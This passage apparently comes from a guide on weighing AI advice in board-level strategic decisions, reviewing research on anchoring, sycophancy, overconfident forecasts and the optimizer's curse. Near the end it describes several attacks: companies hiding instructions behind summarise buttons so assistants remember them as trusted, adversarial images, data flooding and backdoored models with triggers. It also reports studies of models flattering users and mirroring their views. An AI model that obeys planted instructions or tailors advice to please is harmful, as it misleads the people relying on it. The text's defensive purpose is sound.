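Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no extra question. The assumptions group showed the least over-reliance, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not the group with no extra question. An analysis that adjusted for differences between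 participants found that the assumptions group gave less accurate feedback than the group with no extra question. All participants saw and rated the AI's plan before any extra question, so the experiment did not test the effect of forming a judgement before seeing the AI's proposal.

### Thinking first or asking first

In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) ran the closest test to a strategic decision. They asked 393 people to act as members of a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay to justify accepting or rejecting the offer.

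Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. Some could use a GPT-4o chatbot only in the first third of that time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Their essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements about the documents' reliability, and lost points for errors. The score measured how well participants argued, since the task had no correct decision.

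| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did significantly better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it late, while people given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but no two groups given 30 minutes differed significantly on the essay score, so the advantage of thinking first is only a trend.

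Two of the 30-minute groups are especially comparable because both had the chatbot for 10 minutes and worked alone for 20, differing only in the order. Zhi and colleagues also counted the arguments that appeared in people's essays but not in the chatbot's answers. Among people who started with the chatbot, essays from the 30-minute version contained only 0.28 more of these arguments than essays from the 10-minute version. Among people who started alone and then got the chatbot, the difference was 1.80. Anchoring would produce this pattern, because extra time adds little once people have seen an answer.

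Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, found a similar effect among 47 people who wrote about a short story. Those who saw a complete AI answer wrote responses closer to it in wording and sentiment. The AI's answers were accurate, however, so this similarity was not necessarily a fault.

A trial with doctors gives a reason to ask the AI first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult the AI from the start and averaged 85%. The other group averaged 75% when they answered without AI, then 82% after they saw the AI's opinion and could revise. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not significant, but the AI-first group scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

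The AI alone scored close to 90% in this trial, well above the doctors' first answers, so moving towards its opinion generally helped them. But in a strategic decision, nobody knows whether the AI is better than the directors. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians who considered AI output alongside their own assessment outperformed teams that worked in sequence. This is some evidence against separating the two steps, although working in sequence can also mean starting with the AI's output.

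### Keeping the sheet out of the prompt

A person's answer can also influence the AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Yet in 48% of a sample of these cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's, compared with 3% when the AI answered without seeing a doctor's view.

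Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested this more widely in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published medical cases and 21 model configurations. When the prompt included a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, 14 of the 21 became significantly less likely to list that diagnosis. The average drop was 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro showed no drop. Expert reasoning helped every configuration, partly because the AI could repeat the correct diagnosis from the prompt.

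A director who pastes in the sheet and asks for an opinion may therefore get the same view back in better prose and mistake it for independent support. The analyst should give the AI the objective, the constraints and the facts, but not anyone's preferred option or probability. If the directors later want the AI to criticise their view, the analyst can add the sheets after saving the AI's first answer. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered accuracy lost to misleading reasoning, so the analyst should present the sheets as provisional.

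### How the step fails

People may fill in the sheet only because they have to. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 6 of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure, for example by pasting in only the case without their own answers. A busy director can write "50%" as the probability and "new information" as the reason to change course in ten seconds. The secretary can return a sheet that names no observable reason, but can't tell whether its author thought hard about the probability.

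Some people will also ask a chatbot privately before filling in their sheets. Welzel and Vincent excluded 7 of their 54 participants for using outside tools despite instructions not to. If several directors consult the same system, their sheets may agree for that reason, and the board will mistake one opinion for several. Including a question on the sheet about whether the director has already consulted an AI is better than assuming that nobody has.

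A more serious danger is that people defend their first view because they have written it down. In the council experiment, Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the difference between the number of arguments for and against the company's offer. People without AI were more one-sided when they had more time to think, scoring 1.92 points higher with 30 minutes than with 10.

Late access to the chatbot reduced one-sidedness. Among people given 30 minutes, one-sidedness averaged 3.42 for those who got the chatbot at the end and 4.41 for those who never had it, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight people who first argued only against the offer later added arguments for it that also appeared in the chatbot's answers. But almost a third of the late-access group used the chatbot for confidence and reassurance, which could just as easily entrench a first opinion.

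The line on what would change the director's mind is meant to make revision easier, since a director who changes course after seeing the evidence they named is doing what they said they would. None of these experiments tested such a line. Keeping the first sheets private until everyone has revised them should also help, because a director who has defended a number in front of colleagues has more to lose by abandoning it.

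The step can also take time that a group doesn't have. In the 10-minute version of the council task, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late scored about half as much as those who started with it. Many of them couldn't use the chatbot effectively in the few minutes that remained. The drawback was much smaller for the doctors, who spent about a minute longer on each case when they answered first (688 seconds instead of 631). That difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the analysis left out the six doctors who hadn't followed the procedure.

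### When it is worth the time

For routine questions on which the AI has a good record, asking it first may work as well or better, as it did for the doctors. In an emergency with only minutes to decide, filling in the full sheet could do more harm than good. For foreseeable crises, an organisation can write down objectives and constraints in advance so that each person only has to note a preferred option before looking at the AI's answer, though this shorter version is untested.

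A firm usually has days or weeks to decide on a strategic proposal. If six directors each spend half an hour on their sheets, the firm uses three hours of their time before deciding whether to risk 100 million. A more serious concern than the time is that the sheets could lead directors to reject a sound plan. The step is therefore worth taking only if the directors are prepared to change their minds. If their revised probabilities never differ from their first ones, whatever the AI recommends, they are not using the advice the firm pays for.

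## Checking the adviser's known biases and track record

A director who starts at 30% in the market-entry case should support entry only if the AI's estimate of 70% deserves more than about a fifth of the weight. The director can't determine that weight from the proposal, because the same system produced both the estimate and the arguments for it. The firm can learn more by checking how the system behaves on other questions, and an analyst can do most of this checking before any proposal arrives.

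### A leaning towards fashionable strategies

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) had LLMs choose between opposing strategies in seven common business dilemmas. One was whether to make a product stand out (differentiation) or sell much the same product as everyone else (commoditization). The models mostly chose differentiation, whatever company the prompt described. They also preferred using technology to assist workers rather than replace them, and preferred long-term strategies to short-term ones.

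*Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the tests covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The models' preferences often persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons, and detailed company descriptions reduced them only modestly. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both strategies instead of choosing one. *AI Strategy Consulting*, a summary by the University of Duisburg-Essen, advises treating such hybrid recommendations as a warning sign and analysing each option separately.

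Romasanta and colleagues think the models absorbed the good and bad associations of business buzzwords from their training text. This is plausible, but the simulations measured only the models' choices, not what caused them. A consistent preference also doesn't prove that the advice is wrong, since differentiation may suit most firms.

The problem is that a recommendation nearly every firm would get contains little information about any one of them. Suppose that differentiation is right for 60% of firms like this one. Suppose also that the AI recommends it to 95% of the firms it suits and to 90% of those it doesn't:

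```
P(differentiation is right | AI recommends it)
    = (0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.90)
    ≈ 61%
```

The advice has moved the probability by about one percentage point. If the same AI recommended the unfashionable option, the probability that this option was right would rise from 40% to 57%. So it helps to check whether a bold proposal goes against the AI's usual leanings or only against the managers'.

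A firm can measure these leanings with invented cases. The analyst writes short descriptions of twenty firms, ten that clearly suit one strategy and ten that clearly suit the other, and submits each to the AI in a new session. For example, a producer of road salt whose customers buy only on price has little to gain from differentiation. If the AI recommends differentiation to nineteen of the twenty, the same recommendation to the real firm means very little. The invented cases have to be extreme enough for the firm's own strategists to agree on the answers, so a good result doesn't show that the AI can handle close calls.

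The order of options in a prompt can also affect the answer. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), LLMs played a card game that involved repeatedly choosing between lettered decks, and their first choices depended heavily on how the prompt presented the decks. Shuffling the decks reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) warns that small asymmetries of this kind can become stable preferences. Both experiments used simple games, but swapping the order of options in half of the runs takes almost no effort.

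### Forecasts that are too optimistic and too sure

Chen and colleagues found that forecasting biases can be large. They gave GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks for the following week, repeating this for 1,283 contests that human forecasters had once entered. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human forecasters. Returns tended to reverse, so following the trend made the rankings worse.

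In a second test, researchers gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, compared with 1.38% for the past returns it was given and 1.12% for the actual returns in the forecast months. Because monthly returns are so erratic, the gap between the forecasts and the actual returns could be due to chance in this sample of 485 forecasts, but the gap between the forecasts and the past average could not. When the researchers asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, the forecasts averaged 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

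GPT-4o also gave ranges meant to contain a stock's next return 80% of the time, but they did so only 69.3% of the time. Ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the stock's past returns, which require no AI, would have been better calibrated, at 78.0%. But Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which finance chiefs gave 80% ranges for the whole stock market's return, and these contained the actual return only 36% of the time. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but a firm that rejects the AI's ranges as too narrow should check whether its own executives' ranges are any better.

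Better prompts helped only a little. Chen and colleagues tried telling GPT-4o to think step by step, apply a suitable model, or avoid human biases, and also tried adding a summary of research on the specific bias. For forecasts of the whole market, the summary worked best and cut the weight on the latest month by about a third. No prompt made much difference to the optimism of forecasts for individual stocks, which exceeded the past average by 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points a month with the extra instructions and by about 0.61 without them. GPT-4o could list and define the relevant biases when asked, so an AI's ability to explain overconfidence is not evidence that its own forecasts are free of it.

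Most of these tests used only GPT-4o. The researchers repeated the market forecasts with o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found similar trend-following. All four models are now old.

#### Results for 2026 models

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, tested 11 newer models on 1,000 questions about quantities that became known between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance or technology. The models could search a collection of news articles and had to give a range with a 90% chance of containing the answer. None came close to 90%:

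| Model | Share of answers inside the 90% range |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors, so a firm should look for results on the exact model it uses. The models did worst when the answer was a very large number. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the correct answer more than 80% of the time, but for answers above 100,000, most models' ranges did so less than 65% of the time.

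The wording of the request also mattered. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked for a range without naming a confidence level, GPT-5.4's ranges contained the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 75% when they named one. For Opus 4.6, the figures were 67% and 74%. A board should therefore ask for a 90% range and still expect it to be too narrow.

Yes-or-no forecasts have similar faults. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), all the models tested were overconfident about whether and when scientific developments would happen. GPT-5.4 also leaned towards answering yes, and GPT-4o towards no. An analyst can check for such a bias by asking in separate sessions for the chance that a venture succeeds and the chance that it fails. If the two answers add up to 130%, the analyst shouldn't use either in a calculation.

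An overconfident system may still be useful for ranking options. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a model estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only nine problems (10%). Even so, a randomly chosen resolved problem had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unresolved one about 71% of the time. That figure is uncertain because so few problems were resolved, and judging one's own ability at mathematics is unlike judging a market. But if strategic estimates behave the same way, a board could use an AI's probabilities to decide which plans to examine first, and get the probability of success from another source.

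### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its user too readily. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes agreement sycophancy from perspective sycophancy, in which the answer mirrors the user's viewpoint too closely. A chatbot that calls a bad plan excellent shows agreement sycophancy. Perspective sycophancy is harder to notice, because the chatbot may never praise the plan yet still analyse it entirely from the position of the person who wants it.

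*DLawBench* (2026) found the second kind in legal advice. Models started from the client's account of a dispute and used real legal knowledge to support it. Such advice can look sound to anyone who hears only one side.

Strategy may be especially prone to sycophancy because its questions rarely have one agreed answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that every model tested was markedly more sycophantic on subjective questions, and that models yielded more to an authority's opinion than to the user's. According to research cited in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), an endorsement attributed to a verified source reversed most of a model's correct answers, while presenting the user as an expert had almost no effect. A prompt that mentions a well-known consultancy's approval may therefore skew the model's advice more than one in which the chief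 executive claims thirty years' experience.

Background information can also sway an AI's answers. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) tested LLMs on financial tasks and reports that they changed their answers little or modestly when users disputed them, but much more when given personal information about the user that ran contrary to the right answer. Analysts consulting the AI should therefore use an account with no stored history of the firm's leaders and their plans.

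Models also differ in how they respond to flawed instructions. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet with flawed managerial instructions. Some challenged the flawed assumptions and others tended to comply, so a firm can't assume that its own system will flag flawed instructions.

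#### Asking from both sides

The simplest test is to put the same case to the AI from opposite sides. The analyst writes three versions with identical facts: one neutral, one from a manager who favours entry and one from a manager who opposes it. Each version runs ten times in new sessions, with the order of the options swapped in half of the runs. For the market-entry case, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

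| Version of the prompt | Runs that recommend entry | Average stated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 10 | 66% |
| Manager favours entry | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Manager opposes entry | 3 of 10 | 33% |

Changing only the asker's preference moves the estimate below the break-even point of 38.5%, so the estimate can't settle the decision. If it had stayed between 60% and 70% in all three versions, sycophancy would be a minor worry. With only ten runs per version, a difference of three or four recommendations could easily be chance.

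An acquisition allows a stricter version of the test. The analyst can ask the AI what the target company is worth on its own, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The answer shouldn't depend on who asks. Asking whether to do the deal would be a weaker test, because a deal can be good for both sides.

The two-sided test shows whether an AI's advice stays the same when only the asker changes. An AI that recommends differentiation to everyone, supporters and opponents alike, can pass it and still be biased. A good adviser also has to pass the test with invented firms, which shows whether its advice changes when the facts do.

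#### Does sycophancy change decisions?

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found less harm than most experts expected. The 1,500 participants each faced ten of thirty decision problems, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. They first stated which way they were leaning. Some then talked to a chatbot, and everyone made a final choice.

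The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the chatbot than without one. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart. A version instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

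People's choices can converge without their judgement improving, since an AI that gave everyone the same fashionable advice would have the same effect. But on problems with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, so the chatbot was supplying some useful information. Confidence also rose, by 0.14 standard deviations on these problems and 0.12 on those that depend on personal preference.

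These results make it seem less likely that ordinary sycophancy will ruin a decision. They are weaker evidence about boards, where a sponsor may spend weeks refining a proposal with a chatbot before colleagues see it. The participants knew their own leanings, but the sponsor's colleagues see only the finished document and can't tell which arguments the AI supplied to suit the sponsor.

### The optimizer's curse

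Even an unbiased adviser will mislead a firm that picks the option with the highest estimate, because every estimate contains some error and the top option is likely to be one whose error was favourable. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the options are equally good. Suppose that the estimates are right on average and that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The winner's estimate then exceeds its true value by the following amounts on average:

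| Number of options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

In the market-entry case, the AI's figures implied an expected gain of 82 million. Suppose its estimates typically err by 60 million (one standard deviation) and entry had the highest estimate of the ten options it considered. Even if all ten were worth nothing, the highest estimate would average about 92 million. An estimate of 82 million is therefore no sign that the AI has found a worthwhile option. With a hundred worthless options, the highest estimate would average about 150 million.

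LLMs make this problem worse because they can produce a hundred options as easily as ten. The board may also not know how many there were, since a manager can run the same prompt twenty times and present only the most attractive answer. The analyst should therefore record how many options and runs the proposal was chosen from.

#### Shrinking the estimate

The remedy is to move each estimate towards the average for options of its kind, and to move it further when the estimates are less reliable. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions, the corrected estimate is:

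```
corrected = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]
```

Suppose that the true values of options of this kind average zero, with a standard deviation of 30 million, and that the errors again have a standard deviation of 60 million. Then *w* is 900 / (900 + 3,600), or 0.2, and the AI's estimate of 82 million shrinks to about 16 million. The project still looks worthwhile, but a firm that would struggle to survive a loss of 100 million might no longer take the risk.

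With these numbers, the best of ten options has an average estimate of 103 million and an average true value of 21 million. For the best of a hundred, the figures are 168 million and 34 million. Asking for a hundred options instead of ten therefore raises the winner's average true value by 13 million, but it raises the average estimate by 65 million, and a board that believes the estimate will overpay. Multiplying the winner's estimate by 0.2 gives the right average in both cases, so the corrected figure needs no further adjustment for the number of options.

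The correction's accuracy depends on its inputs. Past investments of a similar size can suggest the average and spread of true values. Running the same estimate ten times in new sessions gives a minimum for the error, because the variation between answers doesn't include any mistake that all ten share. If the AI overrates every option by 20 million, the same option still ranks first, but the firm should subtract the 20 million before shrinking the estimates.

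A firm that doesn't trust its inputs can ask someone who hasn't seen the AI's figure to value the winning option. Errors in the AI's estimates partly determined which option won, but if this person's errors are unrelated to the AI's, that selection doesn't inflate the new estimate.

### Where AI advice helps

The evidence in AI's favour is strongest for tasks with clear goals and plenty of information. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI improved the selection of company directors and the work of individual investors, stock analysts and auditors. Ozturk Birim and colleagues, reviewing research on managers, report that people perform better with AI than alone on well-defined tasks, with productivity gains of up to 50% in some field experiments. AI does worse where good judgement depends on knowledge that nobody has written down.

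The same three researchers also tested a way to improve managerial advice. They gave the four models 30 scenarios, some of them strategic, that contained vague or missing information. The models identified the ambiguities, and human experts resolved them before the models gave their advice. This improved the advice at every level of management, and the largest gain was in how well it kept to the stated constraints. The answers were scored by an automated evaluation that people had validated, so the result shows better written advice, not better outcomes for firms that followed it.

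A manager who can state the goal, the limits and the relevant facts is more likely to benefit from an AI's advice than one who hopes the AI will supply them. Asking the system to list what is unclear before it recommends anything takes little effort and provides some of this benefit. The War College team whose AI plan ignored resource limits might have found the problem sooner if it had asked.

Romasanta and colleagues also recommend that firms keep using LLMs for strategy, to widen the range of options while people make the choice. This fits the calculation above, in which the best of a hundred options was worth more than the best of ten, as long as nobody took its estimate at face value.

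### Keeping a track record

A firm that makes one large acquisition every three years will never have enough results to judge its AI adviser on acquisitions. But each proposal depends on many smaller claims that the firm can check within months. When the AI recommends entering a market, the analyst should also ask it for forecasts such as these:

- the chance that the regulator grants a licence by 31 March
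- the chance that a national distributor signs by the end of June
- a 90% range for sales in the first year
- a 90% range for the cost of the first warehouse

Ten such forecasts from each of five proposals make fifty, and the firm can collect them from rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. Forecasts about the market, such as a competitor's prices, can be checked whether or not the firm enters it. Without the rejected proposals, the record would cover only the plans that the directors already liked.

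The record should note the date, the exact model, the prompt, the forecast and the result. It should also include the directors' own forecasts and those from a simple rule, such as repeating last year's figure. Without these comparisons, the firm might discard an AI that is overconfident but still better than its executives, or keep one that does worse than the simple rule.

The analyst can group the AI's yes-or-no forecasts by the probability it gave and check how often the events in each group happened. If events that the AI gave a 70% chance happened 45% of the time, the firm should treat its next 70% forecast as about 45%. In the market-entry case, this would reduce the expected gain from 82 million to 17 million. However, if the 45% came from only twenty forecasts, its standard error would be about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could well be below the break-even point.

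A score for ranges should reward accuracy without rewarding vagueness, since a range from zero to infinity is never wrong. Qin and Andriushchenko use the interval score, for which lower is better. For a 90% range, it is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Suppose the AI forecasts first-year sales of 20 to 30 million, a director forecasts 15 to 40 million, and sales turn out to be 36 million. The AI scores 10 + 20 × 6 = 130 and the director scores 25. If sales had been 25 million, the AI would have scored 10 and the director would still have scored 25. The benchmark takes logarithms first so that the largest quantities don't dominate the average.

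It is easy to read too much into a short track record. If an AI's 90% ranges contain the actual result 90% of the time, it will miss five or more of twenty forecasts only about 4% of the time, so five misses would be good evidence of overconfidence. But an AI whose ranges contain the result only 75% of the time, like several in the table above, would miss that many only about 59% of the time. If the firm instead used fifty forecasts and a threshold of ten or more misses, it would detect such an AI about 84% of the time, with a lower risk of a false alarm. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, but ten forecasts about one market may all fail for the same reason.

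Asking an AI about past decisions is a faster way to build its track record, but it only works for events that its training data didn't cover. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that LLMs had memorised economic and financial figures and could recall exact values. Telling the models to ignore what happened after a certain date didn't prevent this, and neither did hiding names and dates, because the models could infer them from small clues. The study found no such recall for events after the training data ended, so a fair test should use those events, or possibly a firm's own past projects if neither the projects nor their results ever became public.

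A new version of the model needs a new track record, because its errors may differ from the old version's. The analyst can build that record sooner by giving the new model old questions that were resolved after its training ended, without letting it search for the answers.

Good short-term forecasts don't prove that a long-term strategy is sound. An AI can be right about licences and warehouse costs and wrong about whether customers will still want the product in six years. A poor short-term record is more informative, because a board has little reason to trust an AI's 70% probability estimate for the next six years if its forecasts for the next six months are badly overconfident.

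## Asking whether the system could have been deceived

A good track record shows how well an AI forecasts when nobody is trying to mislead it. Strategic proposals are harder because competitors, sellers and enemies have a stake in the decision and can influence some of what the system reads. If that information is false, even an excellent forecaster will give a bad forecast.

Meta-skepticism here means doubt about the basis for a recommendation, including whether someone misled the system that made it. A director practises it by asking where the market figures in a plan came from and who could have altered them. Asking whether the new market is big enough only questions the plan itself. The term is not established in research on planning, and philosophers use it differently. *Meta‐Skepticism* (2023), for instance, discusses doubt that some concepts of knowledge matter more than others.

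Intelligence analysts have a similar practice called deception detection. Western University's *AI and Disinformation* describes a course that teaches it as a set of checklists for deciding when to look for deception, finding out whether it is present, and avoiding it. *Improving Intelligence Analysis* advises analysts to list every plausible explanation of the evidence, which will often include deception. This is harder to do when an AI summarizes the evidence. Someone who reads fifty reports may notice that six of them repeat the same odd phrase, but a board that reads only the AI's summary never sees it.

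Some users never consider that an AI system could be deceiving them. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) examined how people respond to manipulative chatbot behaviour. One participant, who reported knowing little about AI, took a possibly biased suggestion as "objective fact" with "no room for deception or manipulation". Only a few participants were this trusting, and directors may be warier.

### Why a sound argument is not enough

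Suppose the AI's case is that entering the new market will probably succeed because the leading competitor is leaving, its customers will need another supplier, and the firm can supply them. If the competitor is staying and has spread a false story about leaving, the conclusion is wrong even though the reasoning is still good. A director who checks only the logic will approve the plan whether or not the story is true.

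Checking whether a plan sounds sensible has the same limit. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, US Air Force general David Kumashiro describes the human part of the work as looking at an algorithm's results and asking, "does this make sense?" This check catches absurd recommendations but is much less useful against a competent deceiver, who will choose a story that makes sense.

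A missing fact can mislead as badly as a false one, even if nobody intended it, as when Taiwan was left out of the War College exercise.

The inputs also deserve attention because people can check them now. *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph (Pfaff, 2026), points out that operators cannot know in advance whether an AI's plan will work, and that even a plan that fails may have been the best one available. But a board can find out this month whether the competitor has given up its warehouses.

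### Where false inputs come from

#### False signals from a rival

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a night exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground in the Gobi Desert. One side, Blue, used AI-assisted targeting. It was shooting at decoy guns and imitation signatures of troops and units, though it seemed to be destroying the artillery of the other side, Red. Blue's fire revealed its positions, and Red had destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units by the time the organisers stopped the exercise.

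The explanation came from Red's commander, who had reason to make the ruse sound clever. It also doesn't separate the AI's errors from those of the sensors and the officers, and a staff without AI might have fired at the same decoys. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* (Singer, 2025) describes a recent deception that didn't depend on fooling an AI, in which Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. The exercise is therefore good evidence that AI-assisted targeting doesn't protect a force from decoys, but weak evidence that it makes a force easier to fool.

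Some tricks work only on machines. Breaking Defense describes an experiment in which researchers changed a picture of a panda by less than 1%, too little for a person to notice, and an AI then labelled it an ape. Anyone who compared the label with the picture would immediately see the error, but not its cause. Few people can check a market forecast against the thousands of documents it was built from.

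A rival can also deceive the system through public information. The Decoder suggests that armed forces might flood social media with false signals, or disrupt commercial satellite images, to mislead an opponent's AI. War on the Rocks warns that American intelligence systems fed such material could base their recommendations on "synthetic realities". Both are predictions rather than documented cases.

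A competitor can sometimes deceive a system without lying. Tangredi (2021), a retired US Navy captain, suggests testing this on a shopping site by clicking on sale items that don't interest you. Every click is real, but together they create a false picture of the customer. In *AI*, a commentary on military command, Roberts makes a related point about amplifying whatever information an enemy's system weights most heavily. A company that wanted to look weak could do this by publicising every genuine setback and keeping quiet about its successes.

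#### Self-serving documents and hidden instructions

Some websites have a button that offers to summarise the page with the visitor's AI assistant. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found that companies were hiding an instruction behind such buttons, telling the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores the instruction, it can affect answers in later conversations. In links from 60 days of email traffic, the researchers identified 50 different instructions of this kind from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products.

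Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers and signs a contract worth millions with the company that planted the instruction. Rereading the later conversation wouldn't reveal the problem, because nothing in it would look suspicious. Someone would have to check the assistant's stored memories, which most assistants allow, or ask the same question from an account that has none.

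These figures count attempts, and nobody knows how many changed a purchase. Their effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft, which sells both an assistant and security software, reports that several no longer worked on its assistant. But the attempts show that ordinary companies, and not only enemy states, have tried to bias AI recommendations, and that free tools make it easy to try.

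A document can also mislead without any hidden instruction. The British survey of business leaders' use of AI, for example, came from a company that sells data-streaming software. An AI asked whether to invest in that industry might cite the survey and leave out who paid for it.

A more serious attack would change the AI system itself. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes models that someone has tampered with so that they behave normally in tests but harmfully when a particular trigger appears. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, and it can persist through standard safety measures. A board has no practical way to detect such tampering, so the best it can do is confirm the most important facts without using the system.

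#### One-sided briefings

The user can also mislead the system, often without meaning to. A manager who wants to enter a market will probably attach the encouraging research and forget the report on two foreign firms that failed there. In *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, Liu reports that *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, raised a similar concern about models that alter facts to match a user's biases. Sycophancy makes a slanted briefing worse, but even a model that isn't sycophantic can't take missing reports into account.

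The board can check for this problem by having someone who opposes the proposal assemble a second set of documents, then asking the question again with both sets. If the estimate falls from 70% to 45%, the 25-point drop shows how much the original figure depended on the choice of documents. Putting the question from opposite sides doesn't reveal this, because every version uses the same facts.

#### Old data

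An input can be true when recorded but false by the time the AI uses it. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of models that had successfully predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains but began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. Nobody had tampered with the data, but acting on the forecasts would have been as harmful as if someone had.

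The same applies to data from the wrong place. A model trained to find flooded buildings in aerial pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Probasco and colleagues therefore want commanders to ask how a system's data is collected and how often it is updated. For a market-entry proposal, the analyst can label each figure with its date and country, which makes it easy to spot a growth rate from before a recession or from a neighbouring country.

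#### The model's account of itself

The AI's account of its own reasons or confidence can also be false, as the experiment with hidden-information games suggested. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reviews how well LLMs judge their own knowledge. The models can look much like people in this respect, but many differences remain, so a manager who is good at reading a colleague's doubts shouldn't expect to read an LLM's as well.

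A confident tone does not show that the inputs are reliable. A list of reasons does not either, because an explanation may not match how the model reached its answer. The sources named in the explanation are more useful, since readers can check whether they exist, who wrote them and whether they support the claim.

### Five questions to ask about the inputs

A board can turn this kind of doubt into five questions, each with evidence that would answer it:

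| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who gains if we act on this? | A list of everyone who would profit from the decision, including the manager who proposed it and the AI's supplier |
| Which inputs could they touch? | The source, author and date of each input |
| Which single input, if false, reverses the advice? | The expected result, recalculated with each input false in turn |
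| Can we confirm that input through a channel the system does not use? | A record, visit or conversation that doesn't lead back to the same source |
| What would we see if this were bait? | Signs that would be expensive to fake, written down before anyone looks for them |

The list of those who gain should include the AI's supplier, because its interests can affect the answers. Schneier, in *The Need for Trustworthy AI*, gives the example of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. When asked whether Amazon is a monopoly, Alexa said it didn't know, though it would readily criticise other technology companies. A firm choosing between cloud providers should be careful with an assistant that one of them owns.

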